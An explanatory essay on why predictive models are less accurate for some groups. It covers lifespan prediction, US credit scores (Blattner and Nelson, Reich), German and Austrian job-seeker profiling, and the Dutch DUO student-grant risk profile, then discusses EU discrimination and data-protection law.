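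Better data can improve predictions of lifespan only to a limited extent. *Who live longer than their age peers* followed older people for up to 35 years and could explain little of the variation in when they died, despite detailed information on their health and living conditions. It cites an earlier study in which a gene and eight blood measurements added only 3.7 percent to a model's predictive value. Breen and Seltzer cite a 1988 simulation by the demographer James Vaupel, in which people inherited their frailty entirely from their parents. Frailty still explained only 2 to 5 percent of the variance in lifespan.

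A researcher could separate the two explanations by improving the data and checking whether the gap between Black and White men shrinks. The researcher would first report errors in years as well as $R^2$, then repeat the analysis using only the most certain links between records, and then add better measures such as wealth. Poor records would be the likelier cause if the gap shrank at each step. If predictions improved for both groups but the gap stayed, real variation would be more likely, though some unmeasured factor could still be responsible.

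Identical twins would be a stricter test. They share their genes and usually their upbringing, but still often die at very different ages. If ages at death differed more between twins with little schooling than between twins with degrees, better data on genes or childhood could not remove the gap in predictability.

Badolato and colleagues found that men, Black respondents and people with little education also predicted their own survival less accurately. People know things about their lives that no survey asks, so this is weak evidence that these groups' lifespans are more uncertain. It is weak because someone who rarely sees a doctor may not know about a serious illness, and the survey would then miss it too. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's project description, *Forecasting Individual-Level Mortality*, attributes unequal accuracy to unequal variation in lifespans. That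 is plausible, but the group scores alone can't establish it.

None of these findings can be applied to children of immigrants. Hispanic Americans, many of them immigrants, live longer than expected for their incomes, so a group can be poor without having a low average lifespan. Deaths after emigration can also be missing from the data, as births were in the Dutch PreFer data, and Bingley and colleagues had to exclude people who left Denmark.

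Myrskylä offers a clue about parental socioeconomic status (SES), reporting that type 1 diabetes predicts a higher risk of death among people from low-SES families. A model that assumed the disease was equally dangerous for everyone would underestimate the risk for these people, even if their medical records were accurate.

### Insurers, pension schemes and doctors

Models of individual mortality are becoming more important to insurers and pension funds, according to *A Universe of Individual-Level Mortality Models* (Lu, Hanewald and Villegas, 2025). An insurer needs to know how the deaths in each group are spread across ages. It doesn't need to know when any one customer will die, because early and late deaths balance out across thousands of customers.

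Suppose an insurer knows that the less educated group in the example dies three years earlier on average, and estimates that group's ages at death by subtracting three years from each age at death in the more educated group. It would then expect about 9 percent of less educated customers to die before 60, but the true figure is about 15 percent. If it sold them a policy that pays out on death before 60 and set premiums to match expected claims, the premiums would cover only about 60 percent of actual claims.

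A pension scheme that took the same shortcut would budget for an average of 11.9 years of pension from age 65 for each less educated member, counting zero for those who die earlier. The true average is 13.0 years. Fewer of these members reach old age than the scheme expects, but those who do reach it live as long as anyone else. The scheme would therefore underestimate its costs by about 8 percent, even with the right average lifespan.

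Errors in predicted lifespan don't balance out for someone planning their own retirement. *Algorithmic Longevity* (Livingston, 2026), an essay for the Society of Actuaries, discusses using AI to predict lifespan and spending needs in retirement. A retiree who plans their spending around a predicted death at 79 could run out of money a decade or more before dying. In Breen and Seltzer's data, every education and income group included men who died in their late sixties and others who lived past 95. A range of ages would be more useful than a single number, and it should be wider for people whose lifespans are harder to predict.

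Doctors face the same problem when care helps only patients who live long enough. Some cancer screening, for example, takes about ten years to benefit patients. If a risk score ranks Black patients less accurately, doctors who rely on it will more often screen Black patients who die too soon to benefit and turn away other Black patients who would have lived long enough. Moving the cut-off would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

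How a doctor should respond depends on why the score is less accurate. If a patient's records are incomplete, the doctor can ask more questions or order tests. If the patient's future is really more uncertain, tests will add little, and the doctor should give the prognosis less weight. Even good records leave a lot of uncertainty. Breen and Seltzer cite a 2018 study by Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues that used older Americans' insurance claims to predict deaths within a year. The patients at highest risk still had less than a 25 percent chance of dying.

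Some researchers hope to do better with epigenetic clocks, which use chemical marks on a person's DNA to estimate how far their body has aged. *From population science to the clinic?* (2025) argues against using today's clocks for decisions about individuals, even if researchers overcome all technical and biological obstacles.

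## Credit scores and borrowers with thin records

Mortgage lenders usually start from a credit score, which ranks applicants by their risk of falling seriously behind on a debt. The score is calculated from a person's past loans and bills. If it is less accurate for one group, lenders will reject more applicants from that group who would have repaid, approve more who will fall seriously behind, or both. Which error is more common depends on how selective the lender is.

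In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this problem in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to property records and marketing data, and tested a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0. Their low-income group is the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income. Their minority group combines all racial and ethnic minorities, identified from names and addresses. Neither group is defined by migration background or parents' status.

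A rejected applicant never gets the mortgage, so nobody can observe whether they would have repaid it. To avoid testing the score only on people lenders had already approved, Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a rough substitute for mortgage delinquency. Among approved applicants, only 42 percent of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, and people who fell behind on both made up 35 percent of all mortgage delinquencies.

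The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. The gap by income was wider, with an AUC of 0.787 for the bottom quarter and 0.868 for the rest.

### The model or the records

A model trained mostly on the majority might fit the minority badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants, 23 percent of them from minorities. They trained a separate model for each group, and in another test they gave both groups equal weight in training.

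| AUC (Blattner and Nelson) | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore, same sample | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| Boosted trees, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| Boosted trees, a separate model per group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| Boosted trees, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

Neither change made much difference to the accuracy gap. The better algorithm was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for everyone else, but it improved predictions for the others almost as much. This seems to conflict with *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024), in which a machine-learning model predicted default better than a standard score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. Both results can probably hold, because a new model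 can improve predictions for a disadvantaged group and still leave most of the gap in place.

The contents of the credit files matter more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by length, past default and whether they included a mortgage. Disadvantaged applicants more often had the types of file for which scores predict badly, which accounted for 46 percent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

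Sparse records account for only part of that half. A file counted as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. About 70 percent of low-income applicants had a thin file, compared with a third of other applicants. But minority applicants were no more likely than others to have a thin file without missed payments. They differed more in past defaults. Just over half had a serious default on record, compared with just under a third of other applicants, and the score ranks people with a serious default less accurately.

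The other half of the gap appears mostly among people who have never defaulted, so the score is worse at predicting a first default in the disadvantaged groups. The gap didn't shrink when Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their models. This tested whether the gap arises because these groups borrow more from payday lenders, whose loans often don't appear in ordinary credit reports. In a later version of the paper, they suggest that the rest of the gap may be real uncertainty, since minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes. They can't rule out that other data, such as bank transactions, would help.

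### A credit history left abroad

Immigrants are the clearest case of people who lack a credit record for reasons unrelated to how they handle money. Equifax Canada's *A Transforming Financial Landscape* (2024) calls a person "credit invisible" if their credit history is too short for an agency to calculate a score.

American lenders generally can't see foreign credit histories, so immigrants start with a blank credit file. In *Immigration and Credit in America*, Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025) followed 6.1 million people born between 1975 and 1987 through US credit records. They classified 344,000 people as immigrants because they had received a Social Security number between the ages of 21 and 29, a method that leaves out unauthorised immigrants.

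Within a few years, immigrants were about as likely as others to have a credit score. At age 30, they scored an average of 27 points higher than non-immigrants of the same age in the same postal area, and they missed fewer payments. Yet by 37 they were 13 percentage points less likely ever to have had a car loan and 7 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage. Lack of interest in borrowing doesn't seem to explain this, because immigrants sought more credit in their twenties than non-immigrants.

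Each additional year of delay in arriving made immigrants about 2 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage by age 37. Having less time to build a credit history is a plausible cause, but later arrivals also have less time to save and settle into an American career. The study compares access to credit and average scores, so it can't show whether scores predict default less accurately for immigrants, and a high average score doesn't rule that out.

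Blattner and Nelson describe how such a disadvantage could sustain itself. People with uninformative records get fewer loans, so they build less of the credit history that would make their next score more accurate.

### Statistical discrimination

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker explained discrimination as a matter of taste: some employers dislike a group and will give up profit to avoid it. Edmund Phelps in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain in 1977, showed that employers without any such dislike can still treat groups differently. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*. The employer, or here the lender, sees a noisy score and knows which group the applicant belongs to. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the applicant's true quality is

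$$\text{estimate} = \gamma \times \text{score} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{group average}$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. The noisier the score, the more the lender relies on the group average.

Suppose true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in two groups. The score captures 80 percent of the variance in quality in group A and 40 percent in group B. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 in group A and 58 in group B, while one who scores 30 gets 34 in group A and 42 in group B. Estimates for group B therefore bunch around the average, with a standard deviation of 6.3 (10 × √0.4), compared with 8.9 (10 × √0.8) in group A.

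| | Group A (80 percent captured) | Group B (40 percent captured) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 60: accepted | 13% | 6% |
| Cutoff of 60: accepted, out of those truly above 60 | 64% | 23% |
| Cutoff of 40: accepted | 87% | 94% |
| Cutoff of 40: accepted, out of those truly below 40 | 36% | 77% |

In both groups, 16 percent of people are truly above 60. A selective lender finds most of them in group A and misses most of them in group B. If the lender accepts nearly everyone, group B has the higher acceptance rate, mainly because the lender can't identify group B's bad risks. The higher rate helps some borrowers but can harm others, since a borrower who can't keep up with a loan may lose a home.

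These figures assume that the lender knows how noisy the score is in each group. A lender who took every score at face value would accept 19 percent of group A and 26 percent of group B at a cutoff of 60, because noise spreads out the raw scores. More of the loans to group B would then go bad, which would give the lender a reason to adjust for the noise.

Aigner and Cain pointed out that a noisy test needn't lower a group's average pay. Overestimates and underestimates balance out, so if employers paid workers their estimated worth, both groups would earn the same on average. The group with the noisier test earns less overall only if something else lowers its pay, such as employers paying less for workers they are unsure about. When a lender uses a cutoff, errors don't balance out in the same way, because an applicant either gets the mortgage or doesn't.

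### If the scores were equally precise

American mortgage lending is closer to the high-cutoff case. In Blattner and Nelson's data, lenders approved 37 percent of minority applicants and 55 percent of other applicants. To estimate how much of this difference comes from noise, the researchers modeled a lender who combines the credit score with other information, such as the applicant's debts relative to income.

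The model requires an estimate of the risk of borrowers whom lenders only just approve. US regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The default rate on these extra loans shows the risk of borrowers near the cutoff. It was 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for the others. These similar rates give no sign of the stricter standard for minority applicants that Becker's theory would predict, although both estimates have wide margins of error.

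Blattner and Nelson then made the score as precise for the disadvantaged groups as for everyone else, without changing anyone's actual default risk. A lending decision is an error here if a lender who knew the applicant's true risk would have decided differently.

| Simulated outcome (Blattner and Nelson) | Minority: now | Minority: equal precision | Low income: now | Low income: equal precision |
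|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Wrongly rejected | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrongly approved | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Equally precise credit scores would close almost half of the 17-point gap in approvals for minority applicants. For low-income applicants, they would close less than 1 point of an 18-point gap, and wrongful rejections would rise. The paper's main estimate, that equal precision could halve disparities in approval, therefore applies only to minorities.

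The standard deviation of the noise in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income applicants. The score ranks low-income applicants poorly largely because their true risks are more alike, with about a fifth of the variance found among higher-income applicants. Removing noise from the score can't change that. The low-income results are less certain because the bank examinations had a weaker effect on lending to this group.

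### Groups with a higher average risk

The worked example has so far assumed that both groups are equally good borrowers on average. This isn't true of many groups that lenders deal with, including people from richer and poorer families. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. Among those born between 1978 and 1985 who could be matched to their parents, the average credit score in 2020 was 630 for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income and 740 for people whose parents were in the richest fifth. By age 30, 62 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt.

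Missing credit reports explain little of this difference. About 91 percent of Americans have a report by age 30, and the share varies little by parental income.

Bakker and colleagues also tested the score's calibration. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 54 percent of those from the poorest families fell seriously behind in the next four years, compared with 43 percent of those from the richest. The score therefore seems to understate the risk for people from poor families. But among people with the same later repayment record, disadvantaged groups had started with lower scores, which suggests that the score overstates their risk.

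A noisy score can produce both results. If one group has a higher average risk, a larger share of its members with a given score have it by luck, so more of them default. A larger share of its members who repay also only just managed to, so their average score is lower. Blattner and Nelson's simulations confirm that noise can make people from different groups with the same score default at different rates, even if the score has no systematic error against either group.

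Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proved a more general result about groups in which fewer people would repay. For any group,

$$\text{share of creditworthy applicants approved} = \text{share of approved who repay} \times \frac{\text{share approved}}{\text{share creditworthy}}$$

Suppose that 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another are creditworthy, and that a lender's decisions are equally reliable for both. In each group, 90 percent of the people it approves repay, and 30 percent of those it rejects would have repaid. These figures imply that the lender approves 83 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, including 94 percent of the creditworthy people in the first group but only 75 percent of those in the second. Two equally creditworthy borrowers therefore have different chances of getting a loan because their groups have different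 repayment rates.

Under Reich's theorem, a lender can close this gap only if it meets at least one of two conditions. Either people from the lower group make up a larger share of approvals than of creditworthy applicants, or the lender's decisions are more accurate for the lower group than for the higher one.

Hiding group membership from the lender doesn't solve the problem either. Reich showed this with a US Census survey, using people's assets, debts and income to predict whether they paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, in 2016. About 93 percent of people who had studied beyond high school paid, compared with 89 percent of the rest. The model didn't use education, but at every cutoff it approved a smaller share of the reliable payers in the less educated group. Reich grouped people by their own education, not their parents'.

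### Better information instead of a lower cutoff

The usual remedy, affirmative action, would lower the cutoff for the less educated. Reich proposes "affirmative information", which means collecting more data on the disadvantaged group and keeping the same cutoff for everyone. To simulate this, Reich gave the model many more survey answers about the less educated, including whether they had enough food, who lived in the household and which social programmes they used.

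At any cutoff, borrowers repaid a larger share of loans with better information than with affirmative action. Lowering the cutoff initially helped the less educated more. But a profit-seeking lender would respond by raising its standards, so fewer creditworthy people in the more educated group would get loans and the less educated would gain only modestly. With better information, the less educated gained more in most simulations, and the more educated lost almost nothing.

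The mean squared error for the less educated fell only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092, and giving everyone in the group an 89 percent chance of paying would already produce an error of about 0.098. The result is still encouraging, because this small gain in accuracy was enough to change who got loans. Similarly, in Blattner and Nelson's model, removing everything except the credit score from the lender's information doubled wrongful rejections of low-income applicants, from 6.2 to 12.6 percent, while those of higher-income applicants rose only from 3.2 to 3.7 percent.

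Reich acknowledges that collecting data is costly. A check that costs 100 dollars matters little for a mortgage but could eliminate the profit on a small loan. Reich also warns that better information may not help when the cutoff is low. In the worked example with a cutoff of 40, making group B's score as informative as group A's would cut group B's acceptance rate from 94 to 87 percent.

Privacy is a harder problem, because equal treatment would require closer surveillance of poor people than of others. In Reich's simulation, the more educated disclose three financial figures, while the less educated also answer questions about hunger, family and welfare. Researchers have already tried using grocery receipts in place of a credit history, according to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. People who bought cigarettes and ready-to-eat food were more likely to default on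 their credit cards, and people who shopped on the same day each week were more likely to pay on time. Applicants with long credit files wouldn't have to hand over any receipts, while a nurse on rotating shifts could look like a worse risk because of her schedule, not her finances.

Making disclosure voluntary may not protect people for long. If applicants with good records share their data, lenders will start to treat those who refuse as worse risks.

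A complete record of phone, television and energy bills would help people who have never borrowed but always pay these bills on time, but it would also reveal more missed payments among young adults from poor families. Unpaid bills of this kind are the most common source of early serious delinquencies in Bakker and colleagues' study.

In the United States, a lender who wanted a separate score for minority applicants would also face a legal obstacle, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars the use of race in credit scoring. The lender could instead offer an extra check to anyone with a thin file, but fewer than half of minority applicants have thin files by Blattner and Nelson's definition.

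Before collecting a new kind of data from everyone, lenders could test whether it makes scores more accurate for the group it is meant to help, using a sample of past applicants who agree to take part. In Blattner and Nelson's test, payday-loan records, which mostly cover people short of money, did not narrow the accuracy gap.

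## Job-seeker profiling and student-grant checks in Europe

Lenders use scores to turn people away, whereas public employment services more often use them to decide who gets extra help. For these services, a false alarm mainly costs money, while a missed case means that a job seeker loses months of support. When an agency uses a score to look for fraud, a false alarm means that it investigates an honest person.

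### How employment services score job seekers

When people register as unemployed, the employment service has to decide how much help to offer them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to do this. Caseworkers can judge each person's prospects, officials can apply fixed rules such as a minimum time out of work, or a statistical model can estimate each person's risk of long-term unemployment from the records of earlier job seekers.

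A job-seeker profiling model usually predicts whether someone will still be unemployed after six or twelve months. Australia has used one since the 1990s, which weights 18 facts about each person. The Flemish employment service in Belgium also includes data on which vacancies people click on. Published AUCs range from 0.63 to 0.83, and models generally predict long-term unemployment much better than caseworkers do.

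The service must then choose whom to help. Many countries focus on the people at highest risk. Another option is to focus on people in the middle of the scale, on the theory that those with good prospects will find work anyway and help does little for those with the worst prospects.

Flanders provides direct evidence of an accuracy gap by migration background. Kern and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Desiere and Struyven, which found that the Flemish model wrongly classified migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than other job seekers. The model was more accurate than a simple rule but had a larger gap in false positive rates, which a stricter threshold narrowed.

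### Predicting long-term unemployment in Germany

German caseworkers still made these judgments themselves when Kern and colleagues tested models for the task. They used a 2 percent sample of German employment records. The records cover jobs, benefits, job searches and training, but exclude civil servants and the self-employed. They trained four kinds of model on unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015, using 157 facts about each person's age, education, work history and last job, but not sex or nationality. They tested the models on 89,710 spells from 2016, of which 12.8 percent lasted more than a year.

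The best model used gradient boosting and had an AUC of 0.77. Out of 1,000 spells, about 128 would last more than a year. If the service flagged the 100 spells with the highest predicted risk, it would find 37 of the long ones and miss 91. If it flagged 250, it would find 74 and miss 54. The model's accuracy when flagging 100 was 85 percent, slightly below the 87 percent from flagging nobody.

Kern and colleagues then compared how often the model would select different groups under three policies. The table shows the differences in selection rates, in percentage points, for the gradient-boosting model. In the last two rows, the comparison is with all other job seekers.

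| Group (Kern and colleagues) | Really long-term unemployed | Selected: top 10% of risk | Selected: top 25% | Selected: middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +1 | +3 | +7 | −3 |
| Non-Germans, compared with Germans | −2 | −6 | −12 | +23 |
| Non-German men | −5 | −8 | −17 | +25 |
| Non-German women | +2 | −1 | 0 | +13 |

With the same model and the same job seekers, a policy of helping those at highest risk would favour Germans, while a policy of helping the middle half would strongly favour non-Germans. Education explains only part of this. Among people with a high school diploma, non-Germans were still 7 percentage points less likely to be in the top quarter and 19 points more likely to be in the middle half. The type of model also mattered, as an ordinary logistic regression put non-Germans in the top quarter slightly more often than Germans.

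Non-Germans are 12 percentage points less likely than Germans to be in the top quarter of predicted risk and 23 points more likely to be in the middle half, so they must be 11 points less likely to be in the bottom quarter. Their predicted risks are concentrated in the middle. This could be because the model has less informative data on non-Germans or because their real risks are more alike than those of Germans. In lending, noisy records produce the same pattern.

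These figures describe who is selected. Kern and colleagues did not compare error rates between groups, but their results imply that at least one measure of accuracy is unequal. A group's recall equals its precision times the share flagged, divided by its base rate, which is the same arithmetic that Reich applied to loans.

If a fifth of the job seekers are non-German, the model would flag about 11 percent of Germans and 5 percent of non-Germans at the 10 percent cutoff, while 13 percent of Germans and 11 percent of non-Germans would become long-term unemployed. If the same share of flags were correct in both groups, the model would flag 32 percent of the Germans who become long-term unemployed but only 17 percent of the non-Germans who do. For those two percentages to be equal, 63 percent of the flags for non-Germans would have to be correct, compared with 34 percent for Germans. Changing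 the assumed share of non-Germans makes little difference to these results.

An unemployment spell also ends in the records when someone stops dealing with the employment service, so a worker who gives up and leaves Germany may look like a quick success. Germans with immigrant parents are grouped with other Germans, which can change the result of a fairness test, as the comparison of ethnic classifications showed.

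### Austria's AMS model

Austria came much closer to using such a model nationwide. Its employment service, the AMS, began developing one in 2016. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method. A ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the inputs: age group, sex, group of countries of citizenship, education, health problems, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case. The model did not consider motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

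The algorithm of the AMS, Austria's public employment service, sorted job seekers into three groups: people with a high chance of finding a job within half a year, people with a bad outlook for the next two years, and everyone in between (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*). The middle group was to receive the most support. In a note for clients, the AMS explained that outside organisations would look after people with low chances, which would free its own staff to spend time on the middle group.

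Immigrants often have no Austrian work history. According to another paper titled *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Muehlboeck and Kern, 2025), the AMS had separate versions of the model for people whose data might be incomplete, such as immigrants, and for people with fragmented careers, such as young adults. A separate version avoids counting a year of work abroad as unemployment, but it still lacks information about that work. As with noisy credit scores, most estimates will therefore stay close to the group's average. If that average falls in the middle band, nearly everyone in the group qualifies for the most support, including some who don't need it. If it falls in the low band, the AMS sends a newly arrived engineer to an outside organisation along with people who have been out of work for years.

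The model was about 80 percent accurate for both women and men, according to Kern and colleagues, but a model with equal accuracy can still make opposite errors for the two groups. Suppose it is wrong about 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. If 15 of those 20 women but only five of those 20 men found work despite a poor forecast, and the rest did worse than predicted, the model would systematically underrate women and overrate men. Being female or a citizen of a non-EU country lowered a person's predicted short-term chances. Whether this led to more or less support depended on whether the person dropped from the high group to the middle one or from the middle group to the low one.

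Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before the nationwide launch planned for January 2021. It argued that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling and that advisers with little time might simply adopt the scores, which would amount to automated decisions. A federal court lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that decision in December 2023. On 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers made the final decision and could override the score. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, although an extraordinary one was possible.

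Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) no longer had a usable algorithm when the court ruled in its favour. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS deleted nearly everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the system and that one would probably use AI today. The five years of litigation dealt with the legal basis and the role of the advisers, and did not establish whether the scores were less accurate for migrants.

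### Better predictions or more places

An employment service that misses most of the people who will become long-term unemployed can try to improve its model or see more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo worked out when each option finds more of the people who need help in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025).

In their mathematical model, the worst-off people make up a share $\beta$ of the population, and the service can see a share $\alpha$. Outcomes and predictions both follow bell curves. The share of the worst-off whom the service finds is then

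$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha), \Phi^{-1}(\beta); \sqrt{R^2}\right)}{\beta}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the cutoff below which a share $\alpha$ of a standard bell curve lies. $\Phi_2$ is the probability that a person is below both the prediction cutoff and the outcome cutoff when the correlation between predictions and outcomes is $\sqrt{R^2}$. $V$ is recall.

The table applies this formula to a service that wants to find the worst-off fifth of the population and starts with enough staff to see that many people.

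| Starting point | Found now | Found if it sees 30% instead of 20% | Found if $R^2$ rises by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful prediction, $R^2$ = 0 | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| Typical prediction, $R^2$ = 0.25 | 44% | 58% | 49% |

A service that selects people at random gains more from a basic model than from extra staff. Once it has a typical model, extra staff help it find about two and a half times as many additional people in need as a better model would, so they are the better investment unless they cost more than two and a half times as much. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo call this number the prediction-access ratio. They proved that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the service can see exactly as many people as need help. When the service can see only a tiny share of those in need, adding staff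 helps far more than improving the model.

The German employment records gave similar results, although real unemployment spells don't follow bell curves. A model trained on spells from 2010 and 2011 and tested on spells from 2015 had an $R^2$ of 0.15. To find three-quarters of the 15 percent of job seekers who would be unemployed for more than a year, the service would have to see about 40 percent of all job seekers. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model.

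In a follow-up, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) tested which information is worth collecting. In Germany, most of the gain came from data on people's past dealings with the employment agency. Once those data were included, adding places was generally a better use of money than collecting more information. For cash payments in Ethiopia, adding places increased the number of poor households reached far more than slightly better data did. But when the researchers gave more weight to helping the very poorest, better data became more valuable over much of the range they examined.

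Neither paper compares groups, but the reasoning can be applied to the German results by nationality. Under the same assumptions as before, and with equally reliable flags for both groups, flagging the top 25 percent instead of the top 10 percent would raise recall from 32 to 61 percent for Germans and from 17 to 41 percent for non-Germans. The gap would widen from 15 to 20 percentage points, so an agency that looked only at the gap might reject the change, even though it would find more than twice as many of the non-Germans at risk.

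The calculation counts the people a service finds, but finding them is useful only if the service's support works. It also treats false alarms as harmless, which is reasonable when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary meeting with a caseworker, but not when it leads to a fraud investigation.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents could receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the profile gave each student up to 180 points based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Students scored higher if they were in vocational rather than university education, were younger, or were registered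 closer to their parents. DUO treated anyone with at least 60 points as high-risk. Staff then chose students to investigate, following instructions based on the risk categories.

The profile didn't use migration background, and DUO didn't know it for individual students. In 2023 the organisation Algorithm Audit therefore obtained totals for groups of students from the Dutch statistical office. The three facts in the profile, education, age band and distance, have 160 possible combinations. For each combination, the statistical office could report the share of students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. Students with the same combination get the same score, so these totals are enough to estimate which background high-scoring students tend to have.

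Holstege and colleagues re-audited the profile with a method that starts without ethnic data. An algorithm repeatedly split 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters to find groups that the profile treated differently. The researchers then used the official totals to estimate each cluster's background.

| Cluster (Holstege and colleagues) | Share of students | Labelled high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
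|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from home | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to home | 16% | 50% | 41% |

If background were unrelated to the label within each cluster, these figures would mean that the profile labelled about 28 percent of students with a non-European background as high-risk, compared with 18 percent of other students. The real difference is probably larger, because the facts that raise the score are also linked to background within the clusters.

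The profile scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced a 61 million euro compensation plan.

### Selecting more people is not the same as making more errors

The DUO case is evidence of unequal selection. To show unequal accuracy, an auditor would also have to know which students were really living with their parents, but DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 cases. In an invented example, DUO selects 300 of 1,000 students with a non-European background for checks and 100 of 1,000 others, and finds misuse in a tenth of the checks in each group. The table shows two possible situations among the students DUO didn't check.

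| | Non-European background | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 300 | 100 |
| Misuse found | 30 | 10 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |
| First possibility: misuse among unchecked students | 10 | 90 |
| Recall | 75% | 10% |
| Second possibility: misuse among unchecked students | 70 | 10 |
| Recall | 30% | 50% |

DUO's records would be identical in both situations. In the first, the profile leads DUO to most of the misuse among students with a non-European background and hardly any of the misuse among other students. In the second, it leads DUO to a larger share of the misuse among the other students. An official who saw only that the checks had uncovered three times as much misuse among students with a non-European background might conclude that the profile was working, even though the rate of misuse found per check is the same for both groups.

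Random checks would solve this problem, but DUO would need to do many of them. If 5 percent of students misuse the grant, 1,000 random checks in each group would uncover about 50 cases, and the other 950 or so students investigated would be honest. With only 50 cases per group, the estimated share that the profile had flagged would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

The audit's method can't replace these checks. It estimates migration background from education, age and distance, so using it to measure accuracy would mean assuming that students who share these three characteristics misuse the grant equally often whatever their background. An accuracy test would have to check that assumption. The clustering method has a similar limitation when it uses only these characteristics, because it always puts students who share all three in the same cluster.

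### Discrimination law and unequal accuracy

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend the practice if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain's pension rules for part-time workers, because more than 80 percent of these workers were women.

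Showing that DUO's practice fits this definition doesn't require evidence about accuracy. Accuracy matters mainly for the defence, because it's hard to argue that burdening one group more heavily was necessary if a profile finds little more misuse than random checks would. Unequal errors might also count as a disadvantage in themselves, for instance if a model kept overlooking migrants who needed job support. No general rule of EU equality law requires a model to be equally accurate for everyone, and whether it should be is a separate philosophical question.

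Protection also depends on how the group is defined. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers ethnic origin but not differences in treatment based on nationality, the characteristic in the German study. The equality directives don't cover parents' education or income, although the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions social origin. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, warn that algorithms can also sort people by characteristics that no list of protected groups covers. Dutch insurers, for example, charged some drivers more because their apartment number included a letter.

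National law may not fill these gaps. Germany is revising its equality act, but *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) points out that the draft leaves out algorithmic discrimination. The paper gives the example of a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face recognition software failed to identify him. Such software is less accurate for groups with few images in its training data.

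### Data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, but not on age or sex. An agency can therefore compare error rates by sex fairly easily, but it needs a specific legal justification to compare them by ethnicity. The GDPR allows exceptions for purposes including statistics and substantial public interests set out in law. Country of birth is not on the restricted list, but it can reveal ethnic origin, so an agency can't assume it is free to use it.

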